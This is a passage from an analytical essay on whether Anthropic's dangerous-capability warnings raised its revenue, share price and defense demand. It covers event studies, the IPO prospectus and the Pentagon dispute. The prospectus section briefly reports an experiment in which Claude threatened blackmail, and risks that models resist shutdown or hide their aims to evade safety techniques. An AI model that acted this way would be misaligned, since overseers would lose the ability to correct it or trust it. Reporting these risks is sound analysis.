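Much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much. Total revenue for the past 12 months had grown about thirteenfold. If both figures cover the same period, existing customers brought in roughly two thirds of revenue. They had used Claude for at least a year, so they had much better evidence of its quality than a news story about hacking. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year also rose from about 950 to 11,900, and a warning might have influenced some of the new ones.

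### The slowdown in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. If danger sold AI models, growth should have been strong, because the company had a related model on general sale and hacking by AI was constantly in the news. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion to $16.96 billion, after rising by $6.8 billion the quarter before. The increase shrank in dollars, not only as a percentage, so the slowdown was not just a result of measuring growth from a larger base.

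Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* quotes a fund manager who expected competition to push prices down. AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had fallen behind in everyday use. He noted that people had disliked several versions of Opus, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that Fable had problems over customer data retention. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in summer. Astra can explain only a little of the slowdown, since OpenAI began releasing it in September, the last month of the quarter.

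Mowshowitz expected growth to recover because Opus 5.5 was so good. This assumes that customers switch to the best model as new ones are released. If he is right, a warning can at most get them to try a model, and they will leave when a better one appears.

The warnings may still have affected sales. Sales might have slowed more without them, or the publicity might have helped while the break-ins did harm. The evidence covers one company and a handful of figures, so other causes could hide almost any moderate effect.

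### How to separate the warning from the model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's skill and its danger at the same time, so even with daily sales figures, no one could tell how much each affected sales. A security team might have wanted the model just as much if it had heard only about the flaws the model had found.

Anthropic's sign-up records would help show why customers responded. In the first days after April 7, ordinary customers had heard the warning but had no new model to buy. If publishers and insurers, who have little use for hacking skills, signed up with Anthropic much faster that week than the week before, while sign-ups at OpenAI stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the announcement made Claude in general look better. If only security companies hurried to apply, demand for the hacking skill itself would be enough to explain their interest.

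Anthropic also publicized Opus 4.6's skill at finding flaws but sold that model to everyone, which allows another comparison. Requests from security teams after that announcement would show roughly how much interest a claim of skill attracts when the company doesn't withhold the product. Because Mythos Preview was a stronger model, the comparison would tend to overstate the warning's effect.

Companies often ask new customers why they chose a product. The answers would help show whether a warning about a model's dangerous capabilities influenced the purchase, if the interviewer didn't suggest any. A buyer might say that Claude did better than two rivals in a trial, without mentioning that the warning may be why Claude was in the trial. Few buyers would admit that they bought a product out of fear, and some might not know that they had.

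The most direct evidence would come from a sales campaign. A developer could send 1,000 prospective customers a description of the flaws a model had found, and send another 1,000 the same description with a warning that the model was too dangerous for general release. Suppose 60 companies that received the warning asked for a trial, compared with 40 of the others, but 20 in each group eventually signed a contract. The warning would then have attracted interest without increasing sales. Marketing departments often run tests like this, so a developer could find out at little cost whether warnings increase sales. If it ran such a test and then kept issuing warnings, the results would also be unusually good evidence of its motives.

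## How investors respond

Investors react to news faster than customers do. A bank may take months to choose an AI model, but anyone who thinks a warning makes Anthropic more valuable can now buy its shares within seconds. But those shares began trading only in November 2026, after the company had given most of its warnings. Evidence about the earlier warnings comes from other companies' shares and from the prices that private investors paid.

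### Measuring a reaction

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so a rise after an announcement proves little by itself. An event study compares a share's return on the day with the return that the wider market would lead us to expect. The difference is the abnormal return:

Abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

The part in brackets is the predicted return. Researchers estimate *α* and *β* from the share's history. *β* measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, so a share with a *β* of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%. *α* is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move.

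Monday, November 30, 2026 provides an example. Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model for safety reasons, and reports spread that it had found a weakness in a new kind of encryption. Its shares had closed at $91.88 on the previous trading day, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). They closed at $106.45 on the Monday, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%, as 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reported in the South Korean press. The actual return was:

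(106.45 − 91.88) ÷ 91.88 = 15.86%

If *α* is 0 and *β* is 1, the predicted return is 1.45% and the abnormal return is 14.41%. Both values are assumed because the shares had only five daily returns before that Monday, far too few to estimate them. Even if *β* were 2, the abnormal return would be 12.96%, so the general rise in the market explains little of the gain.

The next step is to check whether such a return is unusual for this share. Anthropic's price had fallen about 10% on its second day of trading and risen about 11% on Friday, November 27. Suppose its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The Monday return would then be 1.8 standard deviations from zero, slightly short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. For a share that typically moves by 1%, the same return would be overwhelming evidence that something had happened.

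An event study can show that a price moved unusually on a given day, but not which of that day's news items caused the move. It also misses the effect of anything investors already knew. If a company has warned about its models for years, one more warning may leave the price unchanged even if earlier ones raised it.

### Why security shares fell

Anthropic was still private when it announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so it had no share price to study. Google and Amazon hold stakes in Anthropic, but they are too large for their share prices to serve as substitutes. If a company worth $3 trillion owned $100 billion of Anthropic, a 10% rise in Anthropic's value would add only about 0.3% to the owner's value, which ordinary daily movements in the owner's share price would hide.

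The clearest reaction was in the shares of companies that Anthropic might compete with. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that the security company Zscaler fell 11.4% on April 9 and CrowdStrike fell 7.5%. The main stock indexes rose that day, so both companies' shares probably fell even more relative to the market. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks lost value although they were launch partners in Project Glasswing.

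This was the third such fall in about two months. Security shares had dropped in February, when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for flaws in customers' software. They dropped again on March 27, after the leak about Mythos, and a fund of cybersecurity shares lost about 4.5%.

Security shares also fell in February, when Anthropic was launching a product and had not announced a danger finding, so the April fall could have happened without a warning. Investors apparently believed that Anthropic's models could do some of the work that security companies charge for. That supports the premise that investors take claims about capability seriously, but it doesn't show that the warning made them value Anthropic more highly. Anthropic also may not gain what CrowdStrike lost, because customers could get much of the benefit if AI makes security cheaper.

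The April fall also affected companies that don't specialize in security. Snowflake, which mainly sells data storage and analysis, lost 11.8%, more than any of the security companies CRN listed. CRN notes that Snowflake has a growing security business, but investors may also have feared that AI would replace many kinds of business software.

The timing is also a problem, because Anthropic made its announcement on a Tuesday and the reported falls came on the Thursday, when investors had other news to consider, including analysts' mixed assessments of Zscaler. A researcher who picks the worst day of the week after seeing the prices will exaggerate the effect. It would be better to choose a period in advance, such as Tuesday to Thursday, and add up the abnormal returns.

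The same companies' shares rose sharply on November 30, amid reports that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption.

| Company | April 9, after the Mythos announcement | November 30, amid the encryption reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | −8.6% | +11.9% |
| CrowdStrike | −7.5% | +8.3% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −3.9% | +10.1% |
| Zscaler | −11.4% | +8.8% |

In both cases the news was that an Anthropic model had exposed weaknesses in systems people rely on. Investors may have thought in April that AI would do the security companies' job, and in November that frightened customers would need to buy upgrades from them. Portfolio's *Szárnyal az Anthropic a friss bejelentések után* (2026) reports that an Evercore ISI analyst took the second view, arguing that companies now had to modernize their security urgently. Using figures from the research firm Gartner, the investment bank Oppenheimer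 expects AI-related security spending to grow from $51 billion in 2026 to $221 billion in 2030. A dangerous capability finding can therefore create business for other companies, including some that had nothing to do with it.

### How investors respond to better models in general

Part of investors' reaction to a warning, like customers', is a reaction to the model itself. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) offer a baseline for that part in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They used records covering 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to more than 400 models. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure of AI use, then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with it. The method is the same as estimating *β*, with growth in AI use in place of the market.

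Over the five days around releases by leading developers, shares of the companies most exposed to AI use beat those of the least exposed by 1.7%. After the researchers adjusted for the market and other common influences on returns, such as company size, the difference fell to 0.9% and met only a loose standard of evidence. Releases by other developers had smaller effects. The most exposed companies also gained in weeks without a major release, beating the least exposed by about 0.34% a week.

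Borri and his co-authors also cite an earlier estimate by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang that the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by about 5% after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT. OpenAI made no dangerous capability finding about that model. Investors evidently respond to signs of AI progress even without a warning, so only the additional effect on share prices should be attributed to a warning.

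These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's one-day figure of 14%, because the study averages across many companies and releases, which smooths out large individual movements. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI use and attracts many software developers.

The study separates leading developers' releases from others, but that doesn't isolate the effect of a danger finding. A follow-up could compare leading developers' releases with and without one. It would need to match the models by test scores, since a stronger model is more likely both to receive a danger finding and to excite investors. There have been few major releases, so the follow-up could detect only a fairly large difference.

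### Private valuations before and after Mythos

In November 2025, after investments by Microsoft and Nvidia, CNBC put Anthropic's value at close to $350 billion, according to tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?* In late May 2026, seven weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $965 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* said this made Anthropic the most valuable AI startup, ahead of OpenAI.

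Anthropic's revenue was growing even faster than its valuation, so the increase in valuation may not be due to Mythos. The table shows each valuation divided by annualized revenue at about the same time. The last row uses the company's value when its shares briefly traded just below the offer price, and third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Date | Valuation | Annual pace of revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
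|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $350 billion | Nearly $7 billion (October) | About 50 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| November 24, 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | About 22 |

Between November and May, the valuation almost tripled while annualized revenue rose nearly sevenfold, so investors were paying much less for each dollar of sales after the Mythos warning than before it. The warning may still have helped, because that price usually falls as a company grows and has less room to keep multiplying its sales, and without Mythos it might have fallen further. But revenue growth alone is more than enough to explain the higher valuation, which leaves no premium to attribute to the warning.

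Reporters described Anthropic as worth about 40 times its sales in November, but that multiple is not comparable with 20.5 because the two use different measures of revenue. The higher multiple uses sales over the previous 12 months, most of which came before the company reached its current size.

During those months, demand also strained Anthropic's supply of chips, and the company arranged for much more computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom, which gave investors a reason to expect further growth. Two valuations six months apart can't separate these causes. A better comparison would use offers from the same investors in the weeks just before and after April 7, if anyone disclosed them.

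Anthropic's rise in value produced a paper loss. The company had raised part of its money through notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules treat an increase in the notes' value as an expense. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that these charges made up about $72 billion of a loss of more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026.

Investors also needed to know how a model that most customers couldn't use would earn money. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* presented the restriction as a commercial problem that the June launch of Fable 5 helped to solve. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) had more conventional concerns. It scored the company on matters such as governance, and warned that it would lower one score unless Anthropic showed a credible plan for using several vendors after 2029.

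### Ninety-three pages of risks

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling shares to the public. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the prospectus ran to 335 pages, so risks took up more than a quarter of it. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks when they go public. Many of the 93 pages covered ordinary matters such as competition and regulation.

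The unusual risk factors concerned the technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several of them, and they cover most of the dangers that Anthropic and its staff had already discussed in public.

| Danger | Earlier public warning | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
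| Hacking | AI models can outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws | Attackers have already used AI to find flaws and write malicious software |
| Biology | Someone might use Claude to try to make "something like COVID" | Misuse in biology could do even greater harm than cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair in an experiment | Models might resist shutdown or use blackmail |

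The public warnings and the prospectus cover the same subjects, but the warnings are more vivid. Amodei gave a probability and Kaplan named a disease, while the quoted passages of the prospectus mostly describe what AI in general could do. These passages also present danger as a business cost. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. A reader of a system card may take the danger as a sign that the model is powerful, but a shareholder also has to ask who would pay for the damage.

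Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays the danger down "quite a lot". In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of making AI do what people intend as mostly routine, and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He also thinks it understates how much the company is willing to give up for safety.

Some passages Nolan quotes are blunter than that. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended might decline as a result. Few companies disclose such a risk to prospective shareholders. Still, someone could read these sentences among 93 pages of warnings without learning how likely anyone at the company thought a catastrophe was.

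The warnings are there for legal reasons. An American company that sells shares to the public must describe the important factors that make the investment risky, and buyers can sue if it omits one. A company whose chief executive has put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more could hardly leave that subject out. Disclosure also protects the company, because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to complain about a risk it disclosed. Lawyers therefore tend to include every risk they can think of, so the length of the section is weak evidence of what the company wanted investors to feel.

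But the law leaves the company much freedom over tone and prominence, which are what Mowshowitz is criticizing. Both explanations can be right, since the duty to disclose would explain why the company mentioned extinction, and the wish to sell shares could explain why it did so only briefly.

If Mowshowitz's reading is right, it counts against the intent version of the advertising argument, at least for extinction warnings aimed at investors. A company that believed such warnings attracted money would have featured them in its document for investors. Anthropic apparently used the same reassuring tone as other companies. Its lawyers may have insisted on this, so the tone is only moderate evidence of what executives believed.

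Anthropic was more willing to present dangerous skills as opportunities. According to Portfolio, it named cybersecurity in a recent filing as one of its most important near-term business opportunities. Mowshowitz says that the company's core plan is to have its AI improve later versions of itself, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. CBS found the same process listed among the risks, because a flawed model could pass its flaws on to its successors and people might struggle to detect them. Investors could therefore see self-improving AI as both a reason to buy the shares and a risk, though the plan would appeal to them even without the warning.

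### The first days of trading

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and trading began on November 19. According to Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains*, investors had asked for seven times as many shares as were available. The shares opened 34% above the sale price and closed at $97.17, a gain of 17%. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) notes that the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day.

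The 17% compares what buyers paid on the exchange with a price that Anthropic and its banks had chosen, and banks often choose a price below what investors would pay. It isn't an abnormal return, because the shares had no earlier market price. It also can't measure the reaction to the risk section, which investors had been able to read for more than three weeks. The demand shows that 93 pages of risks were not enough to put buyers off. To learn whether the dangers attracted anyone, we would need to know what the same investors would have paid for a company with the same sales and no warnings.

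Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer a rough substitute for a share price before the listing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that on September 6, bettors on Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day at about 60%. The company reached that value early in the day but ended well below it. The shortfall could reflect the prospectus, slower growth in the third quarter or the general fall in AI shares. Mowshowitz estimated from such markets that news of third-quarter revenue had lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. Researchers could look for a similar change in the hours after the company published its risk factors, though investors were also reading its accounts for the first time.

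Anthropic's shares fell about 10% on their second day of trading. Whether that counts as abnormal depends on the comparison. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft lost less than 1% each, far less than Anthropic. But the chipmakers AMD and Marvell each fell more than 8%, within about two percentage points of Anthropic's fall. Because investors treat Anthropic as a bet on AI, an index of AI shares would be a fairer benchmark than the whole market.

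The share price dropped below $83 on November 24 and reached a low of $73.85 the next day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* discusses high valuations, the cost of data centers, sales by insiders and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download, but doesn't give danger as a reason for the fall. Shareholders may have been concerned about danger but had more urgent reasons to sell.

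### Danger news since the listing

The shares recovered quickly, and on November 30 they rose by the 15.86% in the worked example. Journalists explained the rise in different ways.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, linked the rise in Anthropic's shares to the safety delay. 정 also reported that investors had welcomed the safety measures, but thought that some were simply buying after the price had fallen. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, gave most weight to the encryption rumors and suggested that publicity alone was enough to revive the shares. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentioned speculation about strong November sales and noted that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day's trading.

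The last item does not depend on investors' opinions of AI, because funds that copy an index have to buy a share when it joins, whatever the news. The research firm Intropic had estimated that such funds might buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. The shares had also risen about 11% on the previous Friday, before the delay was announced, and EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) connected that rise with the index. Even that Friday is not a clean comparison, because word of the encryption research began to leak over the same holiday weekend.

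Shortly after 11 a.m. in New York, finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026) reported that the shares were up 7.8% after news of the delay, so about half of the day's gain came later. A researcher with minute-by-minute prices could check whether the shares jumped when the delay became public, when Reuters published its encryption report, or near the close, when index funds tend to buy.

The encryption finding is the closest thing to a test of the advertising argument since the listing. Anthropic's unreleased models helped find new ways to attack some encryption methods meant to protect data even from future quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company said there was no real-world risk today. finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie im Plus* (2026) adds that a group of outside experts agreed, saying an attack would need computing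 power on a "galactic" scale. The shares kept rising that day, and by the close on December 2 they were at $111.78, 5% above Monday's close.

If investors had valued the danger itself, the share price should have fallen once experts told them there wasn't much of it. The continued rise fits better with the idea that they valued a demonstration of mathematical skill. Jake Behan of the fund company Direxion gave roughly that explanation, according to Portfolio. He thought the news had helped the shares by showing how powerful Claude was, though he said the rally had started well before. Behan has an interest in the stock, since MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* mentions that a Direxion fund had just added Anthropic.

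On December 3, Anthropic's shares reached a record of more than $122. Three US government bodies had called for a faster move to new encryption standards, and eight technology companies, including Anthropic, supported them. The headline of *Anthropic-Aktie mit Rekordhoch*, from the German news agency dpa-AFX, attributes the rise to the security warning, but the article offers no evidence beyond the timing.

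Other prices that day suggest some investors took the threat to encryption seriously, even though the agencies had denied any immediate and widespread danger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that at midday Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, was down 8.5% and Strategy, which owns a great deal of bitcoin, was down 13.9%. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were each up about 17%. Investors seem to have sold the companies that broken encryption would hurt and bought those that sell protection. Anthropic also rose, which gives some support to the incentive version of the argument, but its gain was part of a six-day rally with several other possible causes.

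The encryption result was also unusually attractive for a danger finding. It demonstrated a rare skill, and nobody could use it to hurt Anthropic's customers without computers that may never exist. A finding that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon would bring a much more immediate risk of lawsuits and new rules. The market's response to the encryption result is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a biological weapons finding.

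The timing of the encryption announcement counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic planned it to impress investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that cryptographers heard about the research at a private meeting earlier in November. Anthropic gave the results to the outside experts in mid-November, at about the time it was selling shares, and published them only on November 30. The offering raised about $93.5 billion. If the finding had caused all of that Monday's abnormal return, which is very unlikely, publishing it before the sale could have raised about $13 billion more. However, Anthropic had other reasons to wait, since American rules restrict how a company may promote itself while it is selling shares, and the experts needed time to check the work.

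Researchers will need a long time to determine from one company's share price whether danger findings raise its value. Suppose a finding adds 2% to Anthropic's value, and that the company's abnormal returns vary by 5 percentage points on an ordinary day. A researcher would need about 49 findings, each announced on a day with no other important news about the company, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

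## Defense and intelligence buyers

An army or an intelligence agency may want to use a model's dangerous skills itself, while a shareholder can profit from them without using them. Most customers see a model that can break into well-defended computers as a hazard that the seller has to control, but it is a tool for an agency whose job is to read other governments' messages. If danger helps sell AI models to anyone, it should help sell them to these buyers.

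Defense and intelligence buyers have less need than other customers to rely on a published warning, because they can get a private briefing from the developer and test the model in secret on their own problems. After that, they learn little from a public announcement.

Publicity can make a model less useful to defense and intelligence buyers. Once software makers fix the flaws that Mythos Preview found, spies can no longer use them, and foreign governments learn from the announcement what to prepare for. An agency that wanted the model for attacks would prefer that the developer keep it secret, so a developer with only such agencies in mind would have little reason to publish its findings.

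### What the Pentagon bought before Mythos

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Their use began before Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it could not rule out Opus 4 helping someone make a biological weapon. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It made awards with the same ceiling to Google, OpenAI and xAI.

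The Pentagon was interested in Anthropic before the Opus 4 finding, although the company's award came only two months after it. One of the Pentagon's agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company received the clearance before its dispute with the government in February 2026, so the vetting must have started by August 2024, long before the finding. The equal ceilings are also a hint that the Pentagon wasn't paying extra for a model whose maker had warned about it, although a ceiling doesn't show how much the Pentagon spent.

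Anthropic treats defense and intelligence customers differently from commercial ones. Safeguards in the commercial version of Claude can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while the monitor in Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Three months later Anthropic declined to sell Mythos Preview to the public because of its skill at attacking software. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic trusts the American military more than an anonymous customer, but they also show that Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for the kind of activity it considered too dangerous to make available to the public.

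Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud companies run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the model tasks that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people. These tests gave the Pentagon good evidence of what it was buying. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises them, and it cannot see what the Pentagon later asks the model to do, so the Pentagon may know more than Anthropic does about how well Claude handles military work.

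### The dispute over two uses

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person in control.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, a warning about too much power. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. This is nearly the opposite of a dangerous capability finding, because the company was telling a large customer that its product could not do the job. A company that cared only about looking powerful to the military would be unlikely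 to say that.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

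Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote the Pentagon's justification afterward in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

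The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies quickly stopped using Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company about the risks of dealing with it.

Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the company's annualized revenue that February, so most of the loss would have come from other customers. According to Nolan, the company warned in its October prospectus that the dispute could harm its reputation however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

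### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in California and one in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which largely explains why one court ruled for Anthropic and the other for the Pentagon.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 provision on defense purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
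| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a technology product |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |

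In California, Judge Rita Lin decided that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had largely dropped its argument that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. The company can only supply a new model, which the Pentagon tests in turn.

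A majority of the appeals court in Washington held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it under the 2018 law, so the court did not need to find a back door, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

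The ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

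### What the government punished

Before the designation, Anthropic had limited how the Pentagon could use Claude, criticized the Pentagon in public, and published findings that its models could be dangerous. The government might have disliked any of these, so the designation doesn't show that Anthropic was punished for warning about AI. If it did, it would be strong evidence against the advertising argument.

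The judges in Washington based their decision on the limits, while Judge Lin concluded that the real motive was the criticism. Supporters of the Pentagon also emphasize the limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the military cannot plan properly if a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on. Anthropic warns in its petition, as summarized in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On any of these accounts, a company that published alarming test results and accepted "all lawful uses" would probably have kept its contract.

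The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract after the company's 2025 biology finding, and had already designated the company a supply-chain risk when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Mythos warning therefore can't have caused the designation, and the designation isn't evidence for or against the warning's sincerity.

Anthropic's opponents have since used its warnings against it. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the case and pointed to the company's statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world. Someone could argue that if a technology is that dangerous, the government should not need a private company's permission to use it. This is a political drawback of warning, though a far smaller one than the designation.

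### Whether Mythos changed the government's need

When Trump banned Anthropic in February, he wrote that the government did not need its technology. On March 2, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Seven weeks after the ban, Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei to discuss using Mythos Preview in government. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

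On April 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that spies on foreign communications, was already using Anthropic's Mythos model. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify this. The NSA's British counterparts had said they had access through the AI Security Institute. News reports in the California court record also describe NASA deploying Mythos and the White House budget office preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

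Some of these agencies might have returned to Anthropic even without Mythos. Judge Lin had blocked Trump's order on March 26, less than two weeks before the Mythos announcement, so a civilian agency such as NASA was free to use Claude again. The NSA is a better test of Mythos's appeal because the Washington court had left the Pentagon's other designation in force. Pentagon agencies had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but adopting a new model goes well beyond removing old ones. If the reports are right, at least part of the Defense Department wanted Mythos enough to work around the secretary's policy.

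Axios' sources did not know how the NSA was using Mythos. The agency may have wanted it for defense, since most other organizations were using the model to search their own systems for flaws. In June, however, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using it for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. One person close to the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in China and Iran. The NSA would not confirm the report, and it was unclear whether anyone had used Mythos in a live attack.

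The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American banks and power plants, had no access in April, according to a second Axios report, *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as a tool for defending critical software, so CISA would seem an obvious customer. The fact that the NSA got it first fits the idea that the model's skill at attack was the attraction, but the NSA may simply have had more staff able to run the model, or a closer relationship with Anthropic.

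Demand from the agencies did not end the dispute. By May the Pentagon had signed large AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In June parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Mythos gave officials a reason to talk to Anthropic again, but in November the administration was still defending the designation in court.

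The government also needed Anthropic before Mythos. Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten in February to compel the company's services if Claude had been easy to replace. The Mythos talks mattered most as evidence in court. Judge Lin cited them as inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models. In October, 17 former national security officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as evidence of the harm that excluding the company could do, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A finding that a model is dangerously capable can therefore help its developer in a dispute with the government, even if it doesn't lead to a sale.

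### Did a published finding cause a sale?

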